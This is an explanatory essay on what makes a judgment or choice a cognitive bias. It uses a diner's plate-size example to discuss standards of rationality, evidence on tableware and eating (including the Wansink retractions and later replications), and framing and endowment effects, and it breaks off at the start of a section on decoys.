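# Cognitive biases and irrationality: whether a bias is a departure from what a person would choose with full information

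## What it means to call something a bias

A cognitive bias is a pattern in how people judge or choose that departs from some standard of good judgment or choice. Psychologists have documented many biases, including overrating the chance that a plan with many steps will succeed and feeling surer of an estimate than one's knowledge warrants. Many psychologists and economists have concluded from such findings that people are irrational. Whether that follows depends on which standard the pattern departs from, and on whether the person had any reason to meet it.

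Suppose a diner serves herself pasta from the same pot on different evenings. Though equally hungry each time, she always takes 300 grams on a small plate and 400 on a large one. Psychologists call this a context effect, meaning that a feature of the situation changes the choice while the options stay the same. She may want 300 grams and overeat with the large plate, she may want more than 300 and take too little with the small one, or she may not much mind either way. The amounts alone can't show which is true, so an observer who calls the larger helping a bias is assuming something about what she wants.

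A claim of bias has three parts: a regular pattern, a standard that the pattern departs from, and a reason why that standard applies to this person.

A pattern has to have a direction to count as a bias. One large helping is not a bias, and neither are helpings that scatter evenly around 300 grams. In *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, the psychologists Hahn and Harris (2014) take a precise definition from statistics, where the bias of an estimate is its average value over many samples minus the true value. They add that researchers have to look across a wide range of cases before naming the direction. For example, people tend to give too little weight to how common something was to begin with. This makes them too quick to conclude that someone has a rare disease after a positive test, and too hesitant when the condition is common. A researcher who studied only rare diseases would wrongly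 report that people are rash in general.

The diner's 400 grams could depart from the amount she meant to take, from a dietary guideline, from what she takes on small plates, or from what she would endorse the next morning. Calling it a bias means something different under each of these standards. Hahn and Harris found that many studies of bias in social psychology state no clear standard of rationality.

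When people call something a bias, they most often skip explaining why the standard binds. A reviewer in Public Discourse (2023) imagines a parent at a public pool who can save only one of two drowning children and passes over her own daughter because the other child has better prospects. Most of us would find this impartiality callous. A lifeguard on duty, however, is required to show equal concern for every swimmer. A tendency to rescue one's own child first therefore violates a standard that binds the lifeguard but not the parent. Similarly, a guideline of 300 grams gives the diner a reason to eat less only if she cares about something the guideline serves, such as her weight.

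### How psychologists came to use the word

The current usage of "bias" comes mostly from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they argued that people estimate probabilities with a few heuristics, or rules of thumb, which usually serve them well but sometimes produce large errors in a predictable direction, called biases. They compared this to how we judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks. The rule works because farther objects do look less sharp, but it makes us overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on very clear days.

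One of their experiments contains all the parts of a bias claim. People read short personality sketches, each supposedly of someone from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and stated the probability that the person was an engineer. Some were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others the reverse. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability on new evidence, multiplies the starting odds by a factor for how strongly the evidence favours one side. Both sets of people read the same sketch, so that factor is the same for both, and their final odds should differ by a factor of about 5.4, the ratio of their starting odds (70/30 divided by 30/70). The two sets gave essentially the same answers. One sketch, of a married man called Dick whose colleagues liked him, contained nothing relevant to either profession, and people put the probability at one half whichever proportion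 they had heard.

With no sketch, the subjects correctly answered 0.7 and 0.3. Because they used the proportions until they were given worthless evidence, it is hard to object that the experimenters imposed a rule that the subjects didn't accept.

Tversky and Kahneman thought consistency alone was too weak a standard for probability judgments. A gambler who expects tails more strongly after each run of heads could hold a consistent set of probabilities. They argued that he is still mistaken, because he also believes that earlier tosses don't affect later ones. They held that a person's probability judgments have to fit all of that person's beliefs, and conceded that no simple formal procedure can test for this.

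The more pessimistic reading of the research came later, as much from a change of method as from new facts. Hahn and Harris describe experiments from the 1960s in which people saw coloured chips drawn from one of two bags and revised their opinion about which bag it was. People revised their opinions in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule requires, which is a systematic departure from a norm. The researchers nonetheless concluded that probability theory was a good first approximation to human inference. Tversky and Kahneman looked for simple problems on which a particular answer would directly reveal a violation. Such a problem can show that people broke a rule, but not how much breaking it harms them in ordinary life.

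In statistics, the expected squared error of an estimate equals its bias squared plus its variance, so a biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one if its variance is sufficiently lower. Suppose 30 per cent of a population will catch a disease and a researcher samples ten people. The plain sample proportion is unbiased, and its expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 / 10 = 0.021. If the researcher adds one imaginary sick person and one imaginary healthy person to every sample, which is in effect what a Bayesian with no initial opinion does, the estimate is biased towards one half and averages 0.333, but its expected squared error falls to about 0.016. Hahn and Harris show that the biased estimate is more accurate for most true proportions, though not all, so someone who cares only about accuracy should usually prefer it.

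### Whether a bias must be a failing

The Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, treats departure from a standard as central to bias, and says objectionable biases involve "systematic departures from objective norms or standards of correctness". But in *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, a talk on the book's themes, he maintained that rationality can require a person to be biased, even in the sense of the word that carries blame. A reviewer in Public Discourse gives an example in which terrorists threaten to murder a basketball referee's family unless he fixes the last game of the finals. If he obeys, his calls favour one team, so he is biased by any standard of refereeing, but calling the game fairly would be monstrous and foolish. He can't meet the standards of both refereeing and rationality, so he can be biased without being irrational.

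The most common objection to Kelly is that many systematic departures don't seem to be biases. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a referee who misunderstands one rule and always penalises the attacker when the defender is at fault, whichever team is attacking. The reviewer calls him incompetent but hardly biased. Kelly knew of similar cases, such as a person who always makes the same slip in long division, and replied that he was sharpening the concept, not reporting every use of the word. The objection seems right about everyday speech, since we usually expect a biased referee to favour somebody. It has much less force against psychologists, whose textbooks treat ignoring the proportion of engineers as a bias even though it favours nobody.

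A rival view, which Johnson (2024) calls the functional account in *Varieties of Bias*, leaves blame out of the definition. On this view, a bias is whatever leads a mind or machine from evidence that fits many conclusions to one of them. For example, the flat image on the retina fits endlessly many solid scenes. The visual system settles on one partly by assuming that light comes from above, so a shaded disc on a page looks like a bump. In the deep sea, where light might come from below, the opposite assumption would work better. Louise Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, also defends a neutral sense of bias as a bent or tendency, and holds that when human biases do harm, the fault lies in the circumstances in which they operate. Johnson places the functional account close to the view of the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who treats heuristics as tools fitted to an environment,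 and Kelly's account closer to that of Tversky and Kahneman.

The functional account explains well why every learner needs biases, but it is less convincing as an account of everything we call a bias. The threatened referee sees the fouls clearly, so his evidence is enough to make the right call without a bias. Kelly makes a similar point in reply to Johnson in *In Defense of Bias* (2025), arguing that many central cases of bias are not best understood as ways of coping with evidence that leaves the answer open.

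Kelly distinguishes a sense of "bias" that carries blame from one that does not, as when we call a bent coin biased, and he uses the harmless sense to deal with counterexamples. In *Comments on Kelly*, Selim Berker (2025) argues that the distinction can't answer those counterexamples, and that we should doubt whether the word has a harmless sense at all. Kelly replied in *In Defense of Bias* that some uses of the word without an evaluation are legitimate. Statistical usage supports him, since a biased estimate may be the one to choose. Still, Berker's doubt is useful, because readers will probably take a phrase like "plate-size bias" as a criticism, whatever the writer intended. The safest usage is to let "bias" mean a systematic departure from a stated standard, and to argue separately about whether the person was irrational.

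### The standards

Six standards do most of the work in disputes about bias, and the diner can pass some while failing others.

- Truth. A belief fails this standard by being false, and a set of estimates fails it by missing the real value in one direction on average. The diner fails if she regularly believes she has taken 300 grams when she has taken 400.
- Formal rules, meaning those of logic, probability and consistent choice. One of them, invariance, requires choices to stay the same when only the presentation of the options changes.
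- Evidence-relative choice: the best choice by the person's own goals, given only the evidence she has.
- Full-information choice: what she would choose if she knew every relevant fact. Many authors, including the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, add unlimited thinking power and complete self-control.
- The best use of limited thinking. A person meets this standard, and is "resource-rational", if no other way of spending her time, attention and memory would serve her better, even though some systematic error remains.
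- Her own verdict on reflection: what she says about the choice after thinking it over with the pattern in front of her.

Kelly counts truth among the norms whose systematic violation is a bias. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks the only genuine norm is to fit one's beliefs to the evidence. He points out that people who once believed that the sun circles the earth were wrong but followed the evidence they had. He also imagines a man with an inborn sense of north who has no idea that he has it. Blindfolded, the man points north ten times out of ten, yet he is no more rational in trusting his hunch than someone who guesses. The same disagreement arises over choices when a critic compares the diner with someone who knows far more than she does.

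Calling a person irrational by her own goals means only that another option would have served those goals better, given the evidence and thinking time she had.

### Four explanations of one helping

Suppose the diner says she wants to lose weight, but takes 400 grams. She may not know that her new plates are wider than her old ones. Her ignorance makes her different from a fully informed chooser, but her choice may be faultless given the evidence she has.

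Or she can see that the plate is wide and still judges the amount of food by how much of the plate it covers, a rule that works as long as all her plates are the same size. This is an error of reasoning, like misjudging distance in haze. But weighing every meal might be more trouble than avoiding the extra pasta is worth to her, in which case the crude rule could be the best use of her attention.

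A person shows weakness of will if she knows a serving of pasta is 400 grams, thinks 300 would be better, and takes the 400 anyway. More facts about the pasta won't help her. Her choice is a mistake by her own judgment, and by any version of the full-information standard that also assumes self-control.

She may also have an unusual taste and enjoy the sight of a full plate enough to accept some extra weight for it. In that case, 300 grams on a large plate and 300 grams on a small plate are different meals to her, and she breaks invariance only if someone else decides that the plate is not part of what she is choosing.

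### Biases and preferences defined by each other

These explanations are hard to sort partly because "bias" refers to different kinds of things. In a simple formal model, a person has a reward function R, which assigns a value to each outcome, and a planner p, which turns those values into actions. Her bias is whatever makes p differ from a perfect planner. The model's weakness is that it fits almost any bias, even though particular biases alter quite different things.

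| Bias | What it alters |
|---|---|
| Limited reasoning | How many consequences of an action the person works out |
| Availability (relying on what comes easily to mind) | The weight she gives to facts she already has |
| Priming (a cue just before the choice) | Which considerations stand out |
| Noisy choice | The step from values to action, which becomes partly random |
| Weakness of will | The balance between her short-term and long-term wants |
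| Prejudice | Nothing: it is itself a like or dislike, though one she may disown |
| A feed that recommends ever more extreme videos | The wants themselves, over time |

Anchoring, the pull of a number that a person has just heard, may be a flaw in how people estimate quantities, or it may behave like a preference in its own right. Even a preference that a person endorses can be counted as a bias if it conflicts with her other preferences and is overridden when someone reconciles them all into a single ranking.

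What it means to remove a bias depends on the bias. Correcting for availability bias changes a person's estimates but not her wants. Correcting a prejudice removes one of her wants, and someone has to decide that this want, rather than the one it conflicts with, is the bias.

Many definitions make that decision in a circular way. People commonly define a person's real preferences as those that remain once her biases are gone, and just as commonly define a bias as whatever leads her away from what she really prefers. Each definition is reasonable alone, but together they don't determine which of her choices are biased. Everything the diner does at the table fits both the view that her liking for a full plate is a bias, and she really prefers 300 grams, and the view that it is a real preference, and she has no bias to remove. To avoid the circle, we have to identify either her biases or her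 real preferences independently. We can check with a kitchen scale whether she mistook 400 grams for 300, but to learn whether she wanted 400 grams, we need evidence about her wants that does not already assume which helping was the mistake.

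## Plate size and how much people eat

The diner who takes 300 grams of pasta on a small plate and 400 on a large one is a made-up example. Real people probably put more food on a large plate at first, but it is much less clear that they eat more overall. The best trials suggest that any difference is small when people can go back for seconds.

### The buffet study and the retractions

The best-known evidence comes from the Food and Brand Lab at Cornell University, which Brian Wansink ran until 2018. Wansink and Van Ittersum (2013), in *Portion size me*, reported that diners at Chinese buffets with large plates served themselves 52 per cent more food than those with small plates, ate 45 per cent more and wasted 135 per cent more. For these figures to be consistent, diners with small plates must have left about 8 per cent of their food and those with large plates about 12 per cent, so people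 ate roughly four fifths of the extra food they took. The uneaten fifth looks most like a mistake, since diners took food they turned out not to want, although leaving food at a buffet usually costs nothing.

In September 2018 the journals of the American Medical Association (JAMA) retracted six of Wansink's papers. The public radio station WRVO (2018) reported that Cornell had told the editors it did not have the original data and could not vouch for the studies. Two of the six relate to tableware. *Super Bowls* (Wansink and Cheney, 2005) is about the size of serving bowls, and another paper is about the habit of clearing one's plate. The buffet study and the soup-bowl experiment described below are not among the six, according to the full list in Retraction Watch's *JAMA warns readers about all of Brian Wansink's papers in its journals* (2018).

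A Cornell faculty committee found misreported data, problematic statistics, poor record-keeping and inappropriate authorship, according to KQED. In a statement that Retraction Watch reprinted in *Wansink admits mistakes* (2018), Wansink admitted mistakes and poor records but denied fraud. He maintained that his statistical errors had changed the conclusions of at most one paper. He had 15 retractions by October, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Food science researcher Brian Wansink faces two more retractions* (2018).

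Missing records don't show that plate size has no effect, but they are a good reason to give less weight even to Wansink's papers that haven't been retracted. Stephen Holden, a marketing researcher, replied in The Conversation's *Retraction of a journal article doesn't make its findings false* that other researchers had replicated the plate-size finding, citing a meta-analysis (a pooling of many studies) he had led. But that meta-analysis includes several of Wansink's own studies, and Wansink co-edited the journal issue that published it, as Holden disclosed.

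### What the pooled studies and later trials found

Holden, Zlatevska and Dubelaar (2016), in *Whether Smaller Plates Reduce Consumption Depends on Who's Serving and Who's Looking*, pooled 56 studies of plates, bowls and other containers. They estimated that doubling the size of the container raises the amount people serve or eat by 41 per cent on average, but the effect depended on who served the food. They measured effects by d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between people. When people served themselves, d for the amount eaten was 0.70, which is large. When the experimenters put the same portion on a small or a large plate, d was 0.03, or practically nothing.

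So if a large plate makes people eat more, it is mainly because they put more on it. Larger portions lead people to eat more. Rolls, Morris and Roe (2002), in *Portion size of food affects energy intake*, gave 51 adults macaroni cheese at four weekly lunches, and the adults consumed 30 per cent more energy when offered 1,000 grams than when offered 500. The evidence on fixed portions is limited because participants in all ten of those studies knew they were in a food study, and people who know this generally show weaker plate-size effects (a d of 0.31, against 0.76 for people who don't).

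There is more reason to doubt the 0.70 for self-served food. In *Plate size and food consumption*, Kosīte, König and colleagues (2019) looked at the twelve comparisons behind it and found that only four showed large effects, three of them from the Cornell lab. They then ran the first preregistered trial of whether plate size affects how much people eat, publishing their plan before collecting any data.

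Researchers told 134 adults that the study was about the time of day and mental performance, then left each of them alone for half an hour with a large dish of pasta bake and a plate 29 or 23 centimetres across. People could serve themselves as often as they liked. Those with large plates ate 644 kilocalories (kcal) on average, 19 more than the 625 eaten by those with small plates. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 77 kcal fewer with large plates to 115 kcal more.

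The interval is wide, but it counts against the earlier estimate. If doubling the plate size adds 41 per cent, the large plate, which had 59 per cent more area than the small one, should have added about 24 per cent, or 150 kcal. That lies outside the interval. The participants also served themselves and had been misled about the purpose of the study, and Holden and colleagues had found the largest effects under those conditions. A small effect remains possible and might matter for public health. Kosīte and colleagues cite an estimate that a lasting cut of 24 kcal a day would help to prevent weight gain across the population.

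In *Impact of dishware size on energy intake in adult females*, Langfield, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave 50 women breakfast on two days, once with small plates and bowls and once with larger ones. The women ate 395 kcal from the small dishes and 394 from the large. They ate about 100 kcal more during the rest of the day after using the large dishes, but this difference was just short of statistically significant.

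Whether people can take second helpings probably explains much of the disagreement between studies. Langfield and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Clarke's group in which people put less food on plates of 18 and 23 centimetres than on one of 29.5, but could not take seconds. In a 2022 experiment by Sim and Cheon, people ate less from smaller dishes, and only a fifth of them went back for more, perhaps because other people were in the room. When people can return freely and in private, the difference nearly disappears. Someone who goes back for more after a small first helping wanted roughly the same meal whichever plate she had. If she doesn't go back because others are watching, her smaller meal may reflect only embarrassment.

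More recent work has not overturned this conclusion. *Comparing the impact and mechanistic pathways of micro-environmental interventions* (2025) reports two reviews in which smaller tableware reduced eating, in 12 of 12 comparisons in one and 18 of 21 in the other. The reviews overlap heavily, and these counts do not show how large the effect is, since even a 19 kcal reduction would count. Another 2025 trial, *Making Diet Management Easier*, gave people with type 2 diabetes a bowl that holds less than it appears to. The bowl also had a raised line inside to show them when to stop serving themselves, and nurses advised them on using it, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of size.

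A third more pasta is therefore a larger effect than you would expect from the best trials for a whole meal, though it is believable for a first helping. The diner is still a useful example because her case is equally hard to judge however many people behave like her.

### The soup bowl that refills itself

The strongest surviving evidence that people use what they see to decide how much to eat is a soup experiment reported in *Bottomless Bowls* (Wansink, Painter and North, 2005). The experiment sat 54 people at a table with four bowls of tomato soup, two of which were slowly refilled from below through hidden tubes. People with the refilling bowls ate 73 per cent more than people with ordinary ones (268 kcal against 155), but the two groups gave almost the same estimates of how much they had eaten (127 and 123 kcal). The people who had eaten more did not report feeling any fuller.

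Two bowls at each table refilled and two did not, so the groups should have been about equal, but the paper reports 31 people with refilling bowls and 23 with ordinary ones. *Did that bottomless soup bowl experiment ever happen* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes readers who suspected that the researchers had built the bowls but never got them to work.

Lopez, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual cues and food intake*, built the apparatus and repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan and several hundred people. Those with refilling bowls ate 32 per cent more (d = 0.45), according to FORRT's *Bottomless Bowls*, an entry in a public record of replications. The effect is thus real, but less than half the size that Wansink and colleagues reported. The replicators excluded anyone who had noticed the refilling, seen the tubes or known of the original study,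 and usually the rest of that person's table. The 168 people excluded also ate more from refilling bowls, by about as much. Many of them had probably noticed nothing themselves, so this doesn't show that finding out about the refilling makes no difference.

The soup eaters' beliefs were false, so they failed the standard of truth. But many people in the refilling group told the experimenters that, in making their estimates, they had taken the bowl's capacity as an upper limit. This was a sensible way to reason from the evidence they had, since bowls don't normally refill themselves.

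### Why a larger plate might mean a larger helping

Researchers have proposed several causes for the effects of plate and bowl size on how much people eat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a diner's small plate is 26 centimetres across and her large one is 30, which gives the large one a third more area. She covers the same share of each plate to the same depth, so she takes 12 spoonfuls of 25 grams each on the small plate and 16 on the large one. Whether the four extra spoonfuls are a mistake depends on what caused her to take them.

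**She misjudges the amount.** In the Delboeuf illusion, a disc looks larger when a ring fits closely round it and smaller when the ring is far away. Food in the middle of a wide plate may therefore look like less than it is. If the diner wants 300 grams and mistakes 400 for 300, the four spoonfuls are an error both in fact and by her own goals, though she is not at fault for trusting her eyes if she had no way to check. Showing her the weight would bring her back to 300 grams. Telling her about the illusion might not help, because people can know about an illusion and still see it. Wansink and Van Ittersum reported that an hour-long interactive session warning about large plates had seemingly no effect on 209 people at a health conference, who took nearly twice as much on large buffet plates two hours later. That result is open to the same doubts as the rest of Wansink's work.

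The illusion might instead distort judgement on the small plate. *Effect of Shape, Size, and Color of the Food Plate* (2024) reports that people judged the same dessert portion to be smaller on a 31-centimetre plate than on plates of 24 to 27 centimetres, but that their judgements were most accurate on the largest plate. If pasta works the same way, the diner may want 400 grams, and 300 grams on the small plate looks like 400. The four extra spoonfuls on the large plate would then give her the amount she wants, and the small plate would give her too little. Most advice to use smaller plates assumes instead that large plates mislead people into taking too much.

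**The diner takes the plate as a sign of the proper amount.** Wansink and Van Ittersum suggest that people aim to fill a plate to a customary level, perhaps 70 per cent. Some official advice also ties the amount to the plate. The Healthy Eating Plate guideline gives each kind of food a share of the plate, so the amount depends on the plate's size. In *Nutritional Assessment of the Healthy Eating Plate as Graphic Tool* (2025), larger plates led people to expect and serve larger portions of most foods, though not of lettuce. Following such a guideline leads a diner to take more on a large plate.

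Reading the plate in this way can be good reasoning. To continue the invented example, suppose that half of all dishes are light, so that 420 grams is the right amount, and half are rich, so that 280 is right. Hosts put out large plates for six light dishes in seven, but for only one rich dish in seven. The diner can't tell which kind of dish she has, and sees a large plate. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the dish is light are now six to one. If being wrong by twice as much is four times as bad for her, her best helping is the average of the two amounts, weighted by their probabilities:

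6/7 × 420 + 1/7 × 280 = 400 grams.

On a small plate the same calculation gives 300. Both helpings are the best choices she can make on her evidence, so the extra food she takes on the larger plate is not an error, even if the dish turns out to be rich. Knowing the weight would not change what she takes, but learning that the host had grabbed the nearest plates would. She would then take 350 grams on either plate, because its size would no longer be evidence of how much to take. People draw similar conclusions from how options are presented in other choices. At home the reasoning is weaker. If she bought her plates for their colour, nobody chose their size to suit tonight's pasta, and filling each one to the same level is only a habit.

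People often treat one of something as the right amount, whatever its size. In *Unit bias*, Geier, Rozin and Doros (2006) offered people unlimited free sweets and pretzels. People took much more by weight when the pieces were large, and ate substantially more M&M's when the spoon in the bowl was large. Langfield and colleagues considered whether people in their breakfast study had treated slices of toast as units, which could have hidden an effect of plate size, but they found no effect for poured cereal either.

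The diner may simply want one plateful, and be as happy with 300 grams as with 400. She then gains and loses nothing by eating the extra 100 grams, and telling her about them would probably not change her meal. But if she is trying to lose weight, one plateful is a poor rule to use with large plates, and she would want to know. Stanford researchers tested something similar by providing smaller serving spoons in university dining halls. An analysis in *Effect of a portion-size default nudge on meat consumption and diner satisfaction* (2025) found no clear effect on how satisfied, hungry or full the diners felt. Many people may therefore be nearly indifferent between a range of helpings, although the estimate for satisfaction was close enough to statistical significance that a small drop is possible.

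People seem to use the bowl to judge when to stop eating, either at the bottom or about halfway down. In the soup-bowl paper, 61 per cent of people strongly agreed that they usually eat until they reach the bottom of the bowl. In earlier trials in a cafeteria, 83 per cent of people with 12-ounce bowls ate nearly all of the soup. With 18-ounce bowls, 61 per cent finished, and most of the others stopped close to halfway.

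This rule can explain why the diner eats everything on a large plate, but not why she puts more on it. Perhaps she would be content after 300 grams and carries on to 400 because food is still there. The rule saves her from keeping track of how full she is, and it works well when whoever filled the plate judged her appetite correctly. When they didn't, the last four spoonfuls are more than she wanted. Telling her the weight of the food would change little, because she already knows that she is eating whatever is in front of her. Reminding her halfway through to check whether she is still hungry would be more likely to work. The refilling bowl fits this account only loosely. People with ordinary 18-ounce bowls ate 8.5 ounces on average, so most of them stopped long before the bottom. The tubes that refilled the other bowls kept people from seeing reliably how much soup they had eaten.

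### Telling the causes apart

An experimenter could separate these causes by changing what the diner knows. Everyone serves themselves once, on a small or a large plate that the experimenter assigns at random. Some people also see the weight of their food on a scale while they serve it. Others learn that a coin toss decided which plate they would get. Again with invented numbers, each cause predicts a different large-plate meal:

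| Why she eats 400 g from the large plate | What would suit her best | What she eats if a scale shows the weight | What she eats if she learns of the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants 300 g and misjudges it | 300 g | 300 g | 400 g |
| She reads the plate as a sign of the proper amount | 400 g, on her evidence | 400 g | 350 g |
| She wants one plateful | Anything from 300 to 400 g | 400 g | 400 g |
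| She eats until the plate is empty | 300 g | 400 g | 400 g |

Neither message distinguishes people who want one plateful from people who eat whatever is in front of them. An experimenter could do so by serving 400 grams split between two plates, both set down at once. People who want one plateful would tend to stop after the first plate, and the others would eat both.

If the scale leads people to take more on small plates but doesn't change how much they take on large ones, then the small plate was causing the misjudgement. People will surely differ in their reasons, and one person may have several. If the gap between the plates shrank from 100 grams to 60 when people could see the weight, it would be reasonable to conclude that misjudgement had caused about two fifths of the original gap, provided that the causes simply add up.

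This experiment would need about 3,200 people in each group if it used whole meals and aimed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in Kosīte and colleagues' trial (d = 0.07). It makes more sense to measure the first helping, where the effect seems larger, or to use soup, where detecting an effect of 0.45 takes only about 80 people per group. Soup also lets researchers vary the amount people see separately from the amount they eat. In a 2012 experiment at the University of Bristol, *Episodic Memory and Appetite Regulation in Humans*, a hidden pump did this by adding soup to people's bowls or drawing it off while they ate. *Keeping Pace with Your Eating* (2016), which also used a refilling and draining bowl, found that people changed how fast they ate when the two amounts did not match. Adding a display of the true amount eaten to such a bowl would show whether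 people carry on eating once they know it.

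## Choices that change with how the options are presented

The most common test for bias is to present people with the same options in two ways and count any difference in their choices as an error. The experimenter doesn't need a view about what people ought to want. If a diner takes 300 grams from a pot with a small plate and 400 with a large one, at least one helping must be a mistake, and the experimenter doesn't have to know which.

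Let c(S, f) be what a person chooses from a set of options S under presentation f. Invariance requires that c(S, f) = c(S, g) for any two presentations f and g. Description invariance applies this requirement to how the options are worded, and procedure invariance applies it to how the experimenter asks, such as having people choose between two lottery tickets or put a price on each. A related rule, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, concerns changes to the set of options. Someone who would choose A from A, B and D should still choose A from A and B.

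Most experiments show each person only one presentation, so no one can be observed choosing inconsistently. But if 70 per cent of one random group choose A and only 40 per cent of another group, shown the other presentation, do, then at least about 30 per cent of people would have chosen differently had the presentation been switched.

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) point out in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that researchers who conclude people erred because their choices changed with the presentation rely on two assumptions they rarely state. The first is that the person has complete preferences, meaning that for any two options she either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, so there is nearly always a single best option for her. The second is that the presentation gives her no information relevant to the choice.

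### Two prices for one mug

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) randomly divided 77 students into three groups. They gave each seller a coffee mug and asked whether they would sell it at each of a series of prices up to $9.25. Choosers had no mug and said at each price whether they would rather have a mug or the money. Buyers said whether they would pay each price with their own money. The median value of the mug was $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers.

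The comparison between sellers and choosers matters most, because both could leave with either a mug or the money. At $5, the median seller keeps the mug and the median chooser takes the money. Economists call this tendency to value a thing more once you own it the endowment effect. Confusion about the rules doesn't seem to explain it, because in the same paper's earlier experiments, students traded tokens with a fixed cash value at 91 per cent of the volume that theory predicts, but traded mugs and other goods at only 31 per cent.

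The usual explanation is loss aversion, the idea that giving something up feels worse than failing to get it, but this is disputed. In *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, Plott and Zeiler (2005) ran exchange experiments and concluded that people's reluctance to swap what they have is not good evidence of loss aversion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* also describes small-stakes experiments in which people showed no loss aversion.

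Even if the gap is as large as it looks, it doesn't show which group is wrong. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, agree that being handed a mug is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but they note that this leaves open whether the sellers' $7.12 is too high or the choosers' $3.12 too low. Sellers might exaggerate how much they would miss the mug, or choosers might fail to imagine how much they would enjoy it. Anyone who wanted to correct the students would have to decide which group's valuation to change.

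Infante and his co-authors contrast this with energy customers who buy exactly the same product from a supplier that charges more. We can call that choice a mistake, because it is safe to assume that everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. We can't assume a similar ranking between a mug and a sum of money, or between 300 grams of pasta and 400.

It is also possible that neither group is wrong. McKenzie and his colleagues, who doubt that rational people must have complete preferences, give the example of a hat that someone values at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact figure at which she would be indifferent. This differs from indifference. If a student were indifferent between a mug and $5, an extra ten cents would lead her to take the money. If she has no settled preference, she may be as undecided about $5.10 as she was about $5. A student who values the mug at somewhere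 between $3 and $7 can keep it in one group and take the $5 in the other without going against anything she wants. But four dollars is a wide range for a cheap mug, and the experiment gives no independent evidence that the students' values were that vague.

### What a description gives away

Sher and McKenzie (2008) argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that two descriptions can convey different information even when they are logically equivalent, meaning that each is true whenever the other is. A treatment with an 85 per cent survival rate has a 15 per cent death rate, but a listener who is told the survival rate also learns that the speaker chose to talk about survival. If speakers are more likely to use a description when some background fact holds, then hearing that description makes the fact more probable, by Bayes' rule.

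In one experiment, people rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white, and others had the reverse. Among those who rolled three blacks and three whites, 83 per cent of the people whose die had one black side reported the number of blacks, against 36 per cent of those whose die had five. Speakers tended to mention whichever colour had come up more often than they would expect.

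Suppose a listener hears "black came up three times out of six" and doesn't know which die was rolled. If the two kinds of dice are equally common, the probability that the die had only one black side is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70 per cent. If the speaker had said "white came up three times", the probability would be 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21 per cent. The two sentences describe the same rolls, but a listener would be wrong to draw the same conclusion from both.

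Listeners pick up information from how a speaker describes an option, without being told to. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full cup of water and an empty one, and asked them to pour half the water into the empty cup and then set out "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup". People asked for the half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full. Speakers also reveal their opinions through their choice of words. People who read about a brilliant research team were much more likely to report its successes than people who read about a hopeless team with the same record. A manager who gives a bigger budget to a team with "30 successes out of 50" than to one with "20 failures out of 50" is therefore responding to a real clue about what the speaker thinks of the team.

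A 2017 experiment described by McKenzie and colleagues shows that inferences from the wording are enough to produce a framing effect. People rated a basketball player more highly when he "made 40% of shots" than when he "missed 60%". A second group read one of the two descriptions and estimated how a typical player performs. Those who read "made" gave lower estimates. A third group saw the player's complete record, with no framing, alongside one of these estimates, and their ratings showed the same pattern as the first group's. In a follow-up, the effect was much smaller among people who knew a lot about basketball, and so presumably knew how a typical player performs. But they were as susceptible as everyone else to framing in a similar question about a medical treatment.

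McKenzie, Liersch and Sher argue in *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust* that a default usually conveys information relevant to the decision. If an employer enrols new staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out, an employee may reasonably take this as advice to join, just as a diner may take a large plate as her host's judgement of a proper meal. But if the employer chose the default because it was cheaper, the default is no guide to what suits her.

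The most famous framing problem asks people to imagine that experts expect a disease to kill 600 people. In one version, programme A will save 200 people, while programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the other version, 400 people will die under programme C, while programme D has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. A and C describe the same outcome, and so do B and D. Tversky and Kahneman found in 1981 that most people choose A in the first version and D in the second.

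David Mandel argued in 2014 that people naturally understand "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will. Suppose they expect the true number to be 50 higher than stated. Then they would expect A to save 250 people, more than the gamble's average of 200. If they also read "400 people will die" as at least 400, and expect 450 deaths, they would expect C to save only 150, so the gamble is better. Choosing A and D is consistent on this reading. In a 1995 experiment, Anton Kühberger stated both halves of the certain option ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved") and the framing effect disappeared.

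Sher and McKenzie looked at whether the wording of this problem also conveys information. They gave people complete descriptions of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81 per cent described it by the number saved, against 48 per cent of those who preferred the gamble, a result Sher and McKenzie call preliminary. Whichever programme they preferred, people tended to mention both lives saved and deaths when describing the gamble, whereas the standard problem describes both options only by lives saved or only by deaths. Nobody has yet shown why a speaker who describes both programmes by lives saved should be recommending the certain one.

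### Decoys

Adding an option can give someone a good reason to choose differently. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a polite guest who leaves the last apple in the fruit basket but would take it if there were another. His choices violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but they make sense as good manners. The decoy effect is more puzzling because the added option seems to change nothing the chooser cares about.

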